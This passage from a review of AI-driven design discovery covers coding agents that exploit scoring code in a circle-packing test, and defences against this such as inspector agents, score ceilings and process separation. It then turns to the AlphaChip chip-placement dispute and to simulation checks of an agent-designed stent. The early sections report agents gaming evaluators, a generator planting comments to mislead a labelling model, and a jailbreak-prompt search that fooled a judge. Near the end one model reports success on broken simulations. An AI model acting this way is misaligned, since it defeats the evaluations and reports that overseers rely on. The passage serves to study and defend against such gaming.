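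*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a test in which coding agents had to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and make the sum of the radii as large as possible. A second agent inspected every candidate program and flagged those that exploited the scoring code. It flagged 7.8% of the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when the model could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none from a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

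Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps with stronger models, while Ishibashi and colleagues found more exploits. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they measured different things. A stronger model is better at building a database whose parts work together, which reduces the most common kind of gap, but it is also better at finding flaws in the scoring code. Ishibashi and colleagues' finding rests on two models, one task and two runs of each set-up, so it is only suggestive.

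### Defences and their effects

Fixing each flaw in an evaluator as it appears is necessary, but the next search may find another. In one of Dharna and colleagues' accounts, OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek, and the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away with it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders later pushed ramps out through the new walls, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. A better search can also expose a flaw that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent trained with one method reached a supposedly difficult goal 40% of the time by making its character hallucinate, so that an ordinary monster looked like the one it had to find. Earlier methods had used the same software without finding this trick.

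**Held-out workloads.** Testing on new data can reveal that a design has adapted to particular examples. Cheng and colleagues evolved schedulers for cheap cloud computers that the provider may withdraw at any moment. Schedulers evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new workloads, and evolving them on more varied patterns reduced the problem. Too much feedback had a similar effect. A search given feedback on its five worst scenarios cut costs by 13.0%, compared with 10.2% for one given a detailed breakdown of every scenario and 7.7% for one given only the total.

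New data does not help, however, when the scoring method is flawed. The load balancer that ignored 97% of the experts would probably have scored well on any traffic, because the balance formula would have been the same. The call-stack program would have found the evaluator on the stack whatever data it received. To catch such exploits, the hidden test has to check something that the visible test does not, as SpecBench's hidden tests did by combining features.

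**Limits on editing.** Cheng and colleagues observed more and subtler exploits when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked sections. Restricted edits cannot delete a memory limit that is outside the marked section, for example. They also produce less variety, so Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with them and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs new ideas. Restricted editing would not have stopped the call-stack exploit, which needs only ordinary instructions inside the candidate's own code. To guard against it, engineers can run the candidate and the evaluator as separate processes that exchange only inputs and outputs.

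**Score ceilings.** Another defence is to reject any score that is too good to be true. This works best when the limit comes from mathematics. In the circle problem, the circles' total area cannot exceed that of the square, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. A standard inequality then limits the sum of the radii:

Σr ≤ √(26 × Σr²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3, because no genuine solution can score that high. The discarded scores included some above 10 billion, from programs that GPT-5.2-Codex produced without the second agent.

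The ceiling that Sakarvadia and colleagues used for Cloudcast is riskier. The score there is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Genuine programs reached about 0.01, a cost of $99, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost below about $66, so they discarded every program above 0.015. That rule would also discard a genuine program that cut the best known cost by more than a third. Having a person inspect such programs would be safer. Neither ceiling catches an exploit with a modest score. A false result of 2.7 in the circle problem would pass and appear to beat the best human result of 2.634.

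Automated inspection can, in principle, catch an exploit whatever score the program gets. In Ishibashi and colleagues' system, a second agent reads each program's code and judges whether it really solves the problem. If the agent finds an exploit, the search cannot use that program as a parent for new ones. Without this rule, one program with a false high score can soon have many descendants in an evolutionary search.

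The table compares runs with and without the second agent. None of these runs used the database of earlier attempts. The ceiling of 3 applies to the best scores in the runs without the second agent.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 452 | not checked | 2.63599 |
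| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 110 | not checked | 2.63586 |

No impossible score got past the second agent, so it caught the crudest exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid score was the same without it. For the smaller model, which had no exploits to catch, the best score was slightly lower with inspection, perhaps partly because inspecting programs left less of the fixed computing time for writing new ones. On this task, checking scores against the exact maximum worked as well as the agent without using that computing time. Most engineering problems have no known exact maximum, and the agent may be worth using there.

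Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many exploits the inspector misses, though much depends on it. Zhao and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, TRACE, which contains 517 records of agents at work and covers 54 types of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits.

An inspector can also be misled by the design it is inspecting. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. Another project searched for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers, and used a second model to judge the answers. The search ended up collecting prompts that made the judge mistake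 safe answers for unsafe ones. Any inspector that decides which designs survive is part of the evaluator, and further search will favour the exploits it fails to recognise.

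## What happened when machine designs met stronger baselines

A design free of exploits can still look better than it is if the designs it was compared with were weak. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system that arranges the large components of a computer chip. Google's researchers reported in 2021 that it matched or beat human engineers, and Google has since used its layouts in several generations of its processors. Researchers outside the company later compared AlphaChip with an algorithm from the 1980s, a commercial tool and other human engineers, and it lost most of those comparisons.

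### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

A processor contains many small logic circuits, called standard cells, and perhaps a few hundred much larger blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. Macro placement means choosing a position for every macro so that none overlap and the standard cells fit well around them. Commercial software then places the standard cells and routes the wires. Engineers can measure the layout properly only after routing, which takes too long to repeat for every candidate in a search.

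Engineers measure a chip's timing, among other things. A signal has a fixed time to travel between two points on the chip, and its slack is the time left over when it arrives. Negative slack means the signal is late. Engineers report the worst negative slack, which is the lateness of the slowest signal, and the total negative slack, which adds up the lateness of all the late signals. Both should be as close to zero as possible.

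Before routing, placement tools have to estimate how much wire a layout will need. For each group of connected components, they draw the smallest rectangle that contains the connection points and add its width to its height:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Connecting points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) would take about 3 + 5 = 8 units of wire, the width plus the height of the box that encloses them. In *The False Dawn*, a critique of AlphaChip, Markov (2023) notes that the sum of these estimates over a whole chip tracks the routed length reasonably well. Timing is much harder to predict, because it depends on which wires later take the short routes and which have to go around.

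AlphaChip works in four steps:

1. The software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network chooses a grid cell for one macro, then for the next in view of those already placed, until it has placed them all.
3. A simple physical model, in which wires pull on components like springs, positions the clusters around the macros.
4. The software calculates a proxy cost, and the network receives the negative of that cost as its reward.

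With the weights that Google's engineers recommended to outside testers, the proxy is

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The formula does not calculate timing. A chip with 133 macros requires 133 choices before the network receives any reward, so learning from scratch is slow. Google's researchers therefore pre-train the network on other chip blocks and fine-tune it on the block they want to place.

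### The 2021 claim and the first challenges

In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in *Nature*. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main evidence came from five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a processor for machine learning. The detailed results were more mixed. AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst timing violation than the human layouts on all five blocks, but a smaller total violation on only two and less wire on three.

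The paper also reported better results than two conventional optimisers, simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program. Markov doubted that either comparison was fair. The paper gave final chip measurements for RePlAce but not for annealing, and it ran RePlAce on clustered circuits, although the program was designed to place millions of individual components. It also did not report how skilled the human designers were or how long they had worked. The six-hour figure excluded pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 other blocks.

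The first systematic challenge came from Satrajit Chatterjee and other Google researchers, whose paper *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* tested the method on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. They gave simulated annealing more kinds of move and better starting layouts than the *Nature* paper had, and reported that it then beat reinforcement learning. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's. Markov attributes this to the grid, which forced small macros apart.

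Google declined to publish the manuscript and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. Chatterjee sued, alleging fraud in how the company had represented the research, and the two sides settled in May 2024. The main developers reject the allegation and the manuscript's results. According to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, an internal committee found that the manuscript's experiments did not support its conclusions, and short scripts that they gave the committee produced better reinforcement-learning results than the "stronger" annealing. They also quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Outside researchers cannot check either side's results on the TPU blocks, because Google has not released those blocks.

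Google released code in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used it for the first large comparison outside the company, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They had to reverse-engineer two components that Google supplied only as compiled programs. Annealing and human experts again did better than Google's method. Andrew Kahng had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary on it, which he retracted in September 2023. At about the same time, *Nature* added a note to the paper to tell readers that its editors were investigating.

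### Google's reply

*Nature* finished its review in 2024 and did not retract the paper. In September it removed the note and published an addendum that described the method in more detail and named it AlphaChip. One of the journal's editors had written to the developers that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In November, the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

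Goldie and colleagues answered within weeks. They pointed out that Markov had co-written the "Stronger Baselines" manuscript without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. But they mainly criticised the San Diego experiment, to which they raised many objections.

Goldie and colleagues objected most strongly to the lack of pre-training in the San Diego team's tests, which trained a fresh network for each chip. They compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. In the *Nature* experiments on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.

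They also said that the team had used too little computing, with 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of the *Nature* paper's 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. On every block for which the team published full training curves, training had stopped before the results levelled off. The test chips also used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google designs chips at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

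These objections were reasonable. A learning method that has not finished training is as poor a baseline as a badly configured annealer, and testing the new method that way gives little evidence of what it can do.

### The updated assessment

The San Diego team repeated the work with these objections in mind. Its paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review in December 2025. It tests a network trained from scratch and one fine-tuned from weights that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024. The team doubled the recommended training length, used 256 processes to collect training data and restarted runs that failed. It also added two sets of 7-nanometre test cases. One contains Google's public version of Ariane and enlarged copies of it, and the other contains three open-source designs in ASAP7, an academic model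 of a 7-nanometre process.

The team kept 8 GPUs, and Google's own research supports that choice. Goldie and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Google researchers as evidence that more GPUs give better placements, but 8 was the largest number tested there. The same follow-up indicates that extra collecting processes speed up training without improving the final layout. The team also seems to have run AlphaChip properly, since its fine-tuned network reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on Google's public Ariane, lower than the 0.787 of the best result Google had published with the code.

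The team also improved its annealer. Simulated annealing starts from a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros or flipping one. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a harmful one with probability

P = exp(−Δ / T)

where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Here T started at 0.005, so at first the annealer accepted a change that raised the proxy cost by 0.005 about 37% of the time. By the end it almost never did. Accepting some harmful changes early helps the search to leave a mediocre layout. The new version ran 80 searches in parallel and paused nine times to replace them all with copies of the best eight. This idea, from 1994, gave up to 26% better proxy cost than the team's 2023 annealer while using a quarter of the processors.

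The main comparison covers three designs (Ariane, the four-core BlackParrot and the larger MemPool Group) in three manufacturing technologies, which makes nine cases. Annealing had the best proxy cost in six cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing used less routed wire than the fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven cases, and Cadence's commercial placer used the least wire of any method in eight.

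AlphaChip's best result against annealing was on timing. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues write that it had the better total slack in six of nine cases, but their table shows six only if the better of AlphaChip's two versions is counted in each case. The fine-tuned version alone wins at most five. In the same table, the human layouts had smaller total timing violations than the fine-tuned version in every case. The engineers who made them, at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego, spent less than 12 hours on each design.

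### A better proxy cost and a worse chip

The table lists the BlackParrot layouts at 45 nanometres from best to worst proxy cost and shows how misleading the proxy can be.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (million µm) | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,486 | 21,507 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.6 |
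| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | – |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost of the six. After routing, it has 22% less wire than the fine-tuned AlphaChip's layout, and its total timing violation is about a fifth as large. The annealing layout has the best proxy cost and the worst timing. Ranked by proxy cost, the six layouts on this chip are almost in reverse order of their timing.

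The components of the proxy show where the ranking comes from:

- AlphaChip: 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970
- human: 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263

The human layout has better estimated wirelength but a worse total proxy score. It is denser and has higher predicted congestion, and those two terms make up most of the total. Despite the predicted congestion, the router completed the human layout without breaking any design rules. A search that minimises this proxy will spread components out even where that lengthens the wires.

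BlackParrot is an extreme case, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues also measured the relationship on the 7-nanometre Ariane, using 30 AlphaChip layouts with proxy costs below 1.0. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of layouts:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

Kendall's τ was 0.40 between proxy cost and routed wirelength, and 0.09 between proxy cost and total slack. If there are no ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost has less wire in about 70% of pairs but better timing in only about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

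Goldie and colleagues had objected that the team's similar 2023 study used a single 45-nanometre chip, for which the weights were probably wrong, and left out layouts with high proxy costs. A narrow range does lower a correlation, and the proxy may well separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But a search picks its winner from the layouts with low costs, so the proxy has to work in that range. Goldie and colleagues also argue that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since language models learn from the noisy task of guessing the next word. That is a fair defence of training on a proxy, but not of reporting the proxy as the result, whether for annealing's six wins or for AlphaChip's.

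### How much of the difference is noise

Most entries in the main comparison come from a single run, and timing varies widely between runs. The San Diego team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, three times with each of three random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices). Total slack ranged from −60 to −355 ns. Three runs with the same seed gave −164, −228 and −355 ns. Training sometimes succeeded once and failed the next time on the same machine with identical settings.

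Annealing is repeatable for a given seed, but the timing of its layouts also changes from one seed to another. Ten seeds on the same chip gave total slacks between −37 and −141 ns. The main table happens to use the worst of the ten, −141, so it shows a win for AlphaChip, which scored −105. Five of the ten seeds would have reversed that result. AlphaChip's lead over annealing on timing is weak evidence that it is better, because if the two methods were equally good, AlphaChip would still win at least six of nine independent cases about a quarter of the time.

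Other differences are too large to be luck. Over these repeated runs, annealing's layouts needed 11% less wire on average than those of AlphaChip trained from scratch, while wire length typically varied by under 2% from run to run. The average proxy cost was 0.926 for annealing and 0.949 for AlphaChip, with a typical variation of 0.010 for each. On BlackParrot, the gap in proxy cost between annealing and the fine-tuned network was about 0.1 or more in all three technologies. On Google's public Ariane it was 0.011, about the size of the noise. The team did not repeat runs of the fine-tuned network in the same way, which would have been a more useful test of Google's claim.

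### What each method cost

The CPU-hours in the table follow a convention from the *Nature* paper, which counts one GPU as ten ordinary processors. Fine-tuning AlphaChip for BlackParrot took 64 hours:

(8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 ≈ 21,500 CPU-hours

Annealing used 80 processor threads for 11.2 hours, or 896 CPU-hours, about one twenty-fourth as much as AlphaChip. The commercial placer took 20 minutes on eight threads, or under 3 CPU-hours. At the cloud prices that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

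The team gave AlphaChip twice the recommended training, so an ordinary user might spend half as much. With the computing described in the *Nature* paper, six hours would come to at most

(16 × 10 + 512) × 6 ≈ 4,000 CPU-hours

which is still more than four times annealing's total. None of these figures includes pre-training. Google can fairly spread that cost over many chips, since a pre-trained network is reusable, but here fine-tuning alone already costs more than the annealing run it would have to undercut.

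Computing cost matters less to a chip company than to a university. A few thousand dollars is trivial beside the cost of designing a TPU, and Google would pay it for a better layout. Comparing computing costs is useful mainly as a check on the method, because if an older algorithm gets better results with less computing, extra computing cannot explain its advantage.

### The case for AlphaChip

The updated experiments support some of Google's objections. Pre-training improved AlphaChip's results on large designs. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it cut the routed wire from 47.8 to 33.2 million µm. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while Google's pre-trained network produced a usable layout. The 2023 study had therefore understated what AlphaChip could do on such chips. On the three small Ariane designs, pre-training did not noticeably speed up learning,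 although Google had reported a large gain.

Google was also right on a smaller point, that AlphaChip doesn't need information about where another program has already placed the standard cells. In 2023 the San Diego team had found that AlphaChip's layouts used up to 10% less wire with this information. Goldie and colleagues replied that it made no difference, citing results from a TPU block. In the updated tests, AlphaChip did about as well without it.

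The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is a study that Google has described but not published in full. In May 2020, its engineers compared layouts of 20 TPU blocks from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial tools. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts by final chip measurements without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

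A blind comparison on final measurements avoids the proxy problem, and these margins are hard to attribute to chance. They also contradict the San Diego results, in which a commercial tool usually won. AlphaChip may have done better here because it had trained on TPU blocks and was then tested on similar ones, which is how Google would use it. The commercial tools may also have been badly configured for those blocks, or may have improved since. That last explanation is slightly less likely because the San Diego team got similar results from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of Cadence's placer on one chip. Nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right without the layouts. Google says its software licences forbid publishing comparisons that name the commercial tools.

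Google has also used AlphaChip layouts in its chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 sent for manufacture in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, plus 7 adopted in the Axion data-centre processor. They dismiss the suggestion that Google would accept inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar product to protect a research paper, and add that the TPU team took a long time to trust the method. The layouts' use in production is good evidence that they were sound and that experienced engineers found them useful. But it doesn't show how well a modern annealer would have done on the same blocks, and the same is true of Google's other deployed designs.

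Outside adoption is also hard to interpret. In Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chipmaker MediaTek reports extending the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices". That may be a sensible way to use it, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Scientists still disagree about whether AlphaChip improved on earlier methods, but the public evidence is mostly against it. As of November 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results. Others, including one of the paper's reviewers, have reproduced their annealing results. Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to improve core chip-design algorithms with reinforcement learning had not "really panned out", though Synopsys is not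 a neutral party.

The critics' record also has flaws. The publisher of Markov's article has attached an expression of concern to it while investigating its content and disclosures. Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate, which Markov discloses. None of this changes the measurements, which anyone with licences for the Cadence software can rerun from the published scripts.

The updated assessment goes too far in stating that no gap remains for any of the Google objections it lists. ASAP7 is an academic model rather than a process that a factory uses. Google's public Ariane comes from a commercial 7-nanometre process, but its files lack the timing and layout data needed for full routing, so the team could report only estimated wire lengths for it. No public test has yet compared fully routed layouts in a current commercial process. The team's main results also exclude the newer version of AlphaChip,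 which uses a better program to place standard cells, because the team aimed to test the 2021 claim.

Google could close most of these gaps. Goldie and colleagues say that modern chip designs are too sensitive to release, which is plausible for a TPU but a weaker reason for not publishing results on public designs. They point to a 2021 follow-up that used public contest circuits, but those contained only four to seven macros each. Google and DeepMind did not provide benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when a reporter for Communications of the ACM asked for them. Goldie and colleagues had a similar complaint about the 2023 study, whose researchers had not supplied the circuit files behind its main results despite more than ten requests. The updated study's data and scripts are public, although its 12-nanometre results are still normalised to protect the manufacturer's information.

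### Newer comparisons at equal cost

The same questions about baselines and budgets arise in newer work. NeutronGym, from October 2026, compares a trained agent with plain search and a rule taken from physics, and repeats the runs with different seeds. The search baseline shows whether training the agent achieved more than using the evaluations directly for search. The physics rule shows whether the agent found anything that specialists could not have written down beforehand, and the repeated runs show how much of its score was luck. The *Nature* paper on AlphaChip also included a search baseline, but it was weak.

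The simplest baseline for language models is independent sampling, which means asking the model for many programs without showing it any earlier attempts, then keeping the best. Researchers have found that this often matches evolutionary search when both may use the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Comparing the two at an equal number of programs can hide this, because evolutionary search puts earlier programs into each new prompt and so uses more tokens per program. For example, suppose each new program is 2,000 tokens long, and the prompt is 8,000 tokens for evolutionary search but 1,000 for independent sampling. Counting prompt and output tokens equally, a million tokens would produce 100 evolved programs or 333 independent ones.

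Methods should be compared on equal budgets of whichever resource is scarce, which isn't always tokens. If each program needs a two-hour simulation, the simulations take far more computing time than generating the text, and a method that needs fewer of them deserves credit.

### What a fair comparison requires

The AlphaChip dispute has lasted more than five years largely because nobody has run all the methods on the same modern chips under rules that both sides accepted beforehand. Such a test would not require Google to release a TPU design. An outside group could send Google its annealer and settings for the commercial tools. Google could then run all the methods on its own blocks and publish the results in normalised form, as the San Diego team did for its 12-nanometre chips.

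The people who build each baseline should want it to win. Annealing improved by up to 26% once a motivated team worked on it, and AlphaChip's results on the BlackParrot design improved once the team used Google's pre-trained weights. Human designers need the same chance to do well, and the comparison should state how much time they had and what they were trying to optimise. The methods should also start from the same information and have the same freedom to change the design, which was hard to achieve when Starostina and colleagues compared their stent agent with an industrial shape optimiser.

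The comparison then has to use final measurements. For chips, these are power, wire length and timing after routing, with the proxy cost reported only to show how well each method optimised it. Each method should be run several times, and the report should include the average, the best result and any failed runs. Given how much timing varied on Ariane, ten runs per method on each chip would be a reasonable minimum. The reported computing time should include pre-training, divided across a stated number of chips, and the report should also count any time people spent tuning the settings.

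## Rechecking a design in an independent, more detailed simulation

Even a fair comparison depends on the simulator that scores the designs. Engineers often search with a fast, simplified model and can then test the winning design in a slower one that includes more of the physics. Starostina and colleagues did this with one of the stents their agent designed. The more detailed model took up to 39 hours per run, and the agent had no access to it during the search.

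### How the agent changed the stent

The stent starts as a magnesium tube 16 mm across, which a laser cuts into five rings of zigzag struts joined by eight links. A machine crimps the stent to a diameter of about 10 mm on a balloon, which then expands it to about 23 mm. Most of the strain occurs in 60 U-shaped bends called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it tolerates less stretching than the metals in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether deployment damages the stent.

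The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and described each design in a short text file. The file held roughly 1,650 values: 27 for each crown, three for each link and a few for the whole stent. Most of these values described smooth bumps that added or removed metal along a crown's edge. Ordinary software then built the shape, divided it into about 37,000 small elements (the mesh) and calculated the strain in each. The crowns had the same names in the results as in the design file, so the agent could match a high strain to the values that might reduce it. The agent had to predict the main results before each simulation.

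The objective was the strain level that only six of the 60 crowns exceeded. Over the fifteen simulations it fell 32%, from 0.160 to 0.109, with three quarters of the reduction coming from the first three designs. The language-model calls cost $19. The search was smaller than the figure of 1,650 values suggests, because the agent usually gave whole groups of crowns the same shape. Listing each group's values once, a typical design takes only 27 to 40 values.

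Tosca, which moves about 17,600 points on the stent's surface, had the same budget. It reduced the objective by 10% at its third simulation, but its later designs were worse. The quantity it was set to reduce, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, kept falling until it was 39% below its starting value. Meanwhile, strain built up beside those surfaces, in small patches near the links and supports that the set-up held fixed.

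Tosca did much better when it started from a design with struts of uniform width, a fix that the language model had proposed in a single reply. The table compares each method's best valid design with the original stent.

| Method | Objective | Most strained crown | Most strained element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original stent | −10% | −3% | +5% |
| Tosca, from the quick fix | −20% | −21% | −17% |

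Starostina and colleagues conclude that Tosca refines a sound design well but could not change this stent's proportions. They think an expert using different settings might still optimise the stent with it. Two set-ups closer to the scoring rule did not beat the original stent. The agent completed only one run with the finished system, so nobody knows how much its 32% result would vary between runs, and repeated runs had changed the assessment of AlphaChip.

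### The check in a model of the full deployment

Dirk Steglich and Jacques Besson had built a much more detailed model of the stent than the one used in the search, and Steglich ran the original design and one of the agent's earlier designs through it.

| | Model used in the search | Full-deployment model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | expansion, release | crimping, release, expansion, release |
| Magnesium alloy | Mg-4Y-3Gd | ZX10 |
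| Reversed bending and damage | left out | included |
| Time per run | about 2 hours | 17 and 39 hours |
| Crown strain, agent's design against the original | 25% lower | 14% lower |

The 25% and 14% gains in the last row measure different quantities, so the drop between them is not evidence of the optimizer's curse, in which the winner's score shrinks when engineers measure the same quantity again. In the search's model, the stent opened by 7 mm, from 16 to 23 mm. In the full model, it closed by 6 mm and then opened by 13 mm, and the metal accumulated permanent strain in both directions. The alloy was different too. The agent's design was about 12% less strained after crimping and release alone, although the search had never scored that step.

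Random variation in scores can explain only a little of the difference. Rebuilding a design changes its score by roughly 1% of the original stent's value, so choosing the best of fifteen equally good designs would inflate the gain by less than two percentage points. Errors in the simpler model may explain some of the remaining gap, but one redesign is not enough to separate their effect from that of the change in what the engineers measured.

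The damage results favoured the agent's design more strongly. The full model tracks porosity, the share of the metal's volume taken up by tiny voids that grow and join before it breaks. At full expansion, the worst spot in the agent's design had a porosity of 1.2%, against 3.4% in the original, which Starostina and colleagues report as 63% less damage. Damage started later in the agent's design and the gap then widened, so the reduction was only a third at a diameter of 20 mm and about half at 22 mm.

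The full model also showed disadvantages that the search could not have detected. The new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing crowns touched when it was fully crimped. Because the agent had spread the strain over a larger area, 8.6% of the new stent's metal passed the porosity at which voids begin to join, compared with 7.0% of the old one's. The objective rewarded lower peaks but did not account for the amount of strained metal.

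This is good evidence that the agent had not just exploited the simplified model, because the detailed model existed for another purpose and included physics that the search's model lacked. However, a colleague at the same research centre did the check, it covered only one design, and both models could share errors. The 32% design has not had the same check. The two detailed runs took 96 core-hours, three times as many as all fifteen simulations in the agent's final search combined, which helps explain why there were only two.

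### Rebuilding and remeshing

Every new stent gets a new mesh, and the exact positions of the mesh elements affect the stent's score. Starostina and colleagues measured this noise by rebuilding four stents with struts 0.001 mm thinner. The change should have lowered each score by about 0.0002, but all four scores rose. These stents were the best designs of their searches, so their original scores were probably low by chance, an example of the optimizer's curse.

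The researchers estimated the scatter of a single score from the four changes d:

s = √(mean of d²) / √2 ≈ 0.0015

The difference between two scores varies by √2 × s, or about 0.002, and doubling this gives the threshold of 0.004. The agent's improvement of 0.052 is thirteen times that threshold. Constraints can be noisier than the objective. The stent's shortening during expansion varied by 0.06 mm between rebuilds, twice the tolerance on its limit, and one design that had met the limit violated it when rebuilt.

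Rebuilding reveals the scatter between meshes of similar fineness, but it can't reveal an error that they all share. Engineers look for that by repeating the calculation with smaller and smaller elements until the answer settles, which they call mesh convergence. A simpler test in the same study, a plate with a hole in it, shows why this matters after a search. Tosca reshaped the hole to reduce the peak stress, using a mesh with 16 elements around a quarter of the edge. Finer meshes gave higher stresses for the same design:

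| Elements around a quarter of the hole | Peak stress in Tosca's design |
|---|---|
| 16 | 95.5 MPa |
| 96 | 109.4 MPa |
| 192 | 111.4 MPa |

Tosca's design had a sharp step in the edge of the hole that the coarse mesh could not resolve. On that mesh, the design's peak stress was 41% lower than that of the original circular hole, compared with 36% lower on the mesh with 96 elements. The coarse mesh also made the language models' designs look 4 to 10% better, but their shapes consisted of smooth bumps, which left less fine detail unresolved.

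The last two rows also allow a rough estimate of the remaining error. If halving the element size divides the error by 2^p, then

converged value ≈ fine result + (fine result − coarse result) / (2^p − 1)

This gives 112.1 MPa with p = 2, a common value for well-behaved problems, and 113.4 MPa with p = 1, which may better suit a shape with a sharp step. Either way, the result from the 192-element mesh is close enough to judge the design, but the result from the 16-element mesh is not.

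Remeshing can also remove nearly all of a gain. On a small test problem with a single crown, the conventional optimiser COBYLA found a design with 4.8% less strain than the original. On a mesh 1.5 times finer, the improvement was 0.4%. For the full stent, the agent's closing summary listed mesh refinement among the checks still to do.

### Testing whether the agent used the results

A language model might propose good stents from general knowledge while making little use of the simulation results. To test this, Starostina and colleagues replayed the agent's run to the end of its first round, then continued it four separate times from that point. Two continuations received the real results. For the other two, the researchers shuffled the strains between crowns of the same kind, so the values were plausible but in the wrong places.

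Each pair of continuations produced 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained in the next designs. With shuffled results, 14 of the 18 were among the five crowns that the false table listed as worst, and only one was among the five that were actually worst. With real results, 12 of the 18 were among the true worst five. Random guesses would have put one or two there, so the agent was clearly using the table.

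The designs themselves are weaker evidence. When the researchers repeated the test just before the agent's best design, both continuations with real results targeted the crowns that were actually most strained, and neither continuation with shuffled results did. But with shuffled results, the largest reinforcement did not move to the crowns that the table showed as worst. In the original run, the corrections to single crowns at this late stage were also too small to change the score by more than the rebuild noise. The test therefore shows that the agent used the detailed results, but not that they produced most of the 32%.

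General knowledge also seems to have protected the agent from a fault in the simulator. The simulation holds the stent at three support points, which artificially strain the nearby crowns. In a separate trial, the researchers gave the language model the same numbers with every mention of stents and physics removed. The language model then moved a link away from one of the supported crowns, which did not improve the objective and increased the stent's shortening by 66%. This was a single reply, so it is only an illustration.

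### When the simulation set-up is wrong

People wrote the stent simulation, and the agent could not change it. Starostina and colleagues tested a setup without that protection, asking six language models to write a complete study, including the material, loads, objective and limits. The task was to shape a bar so that pulling it caused as little strain as possible, and the researchers already knew the best answer.

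Five of the models wrote a correct study in ten of their eleven sessions and found the best shape in nine of those ten. The other model, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one session out of nine. In five, its starting design never ran. In the other three, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. One of these simulations used a material that could not deform permanently, one had a pulling force of zero, and one produced no strain at all.

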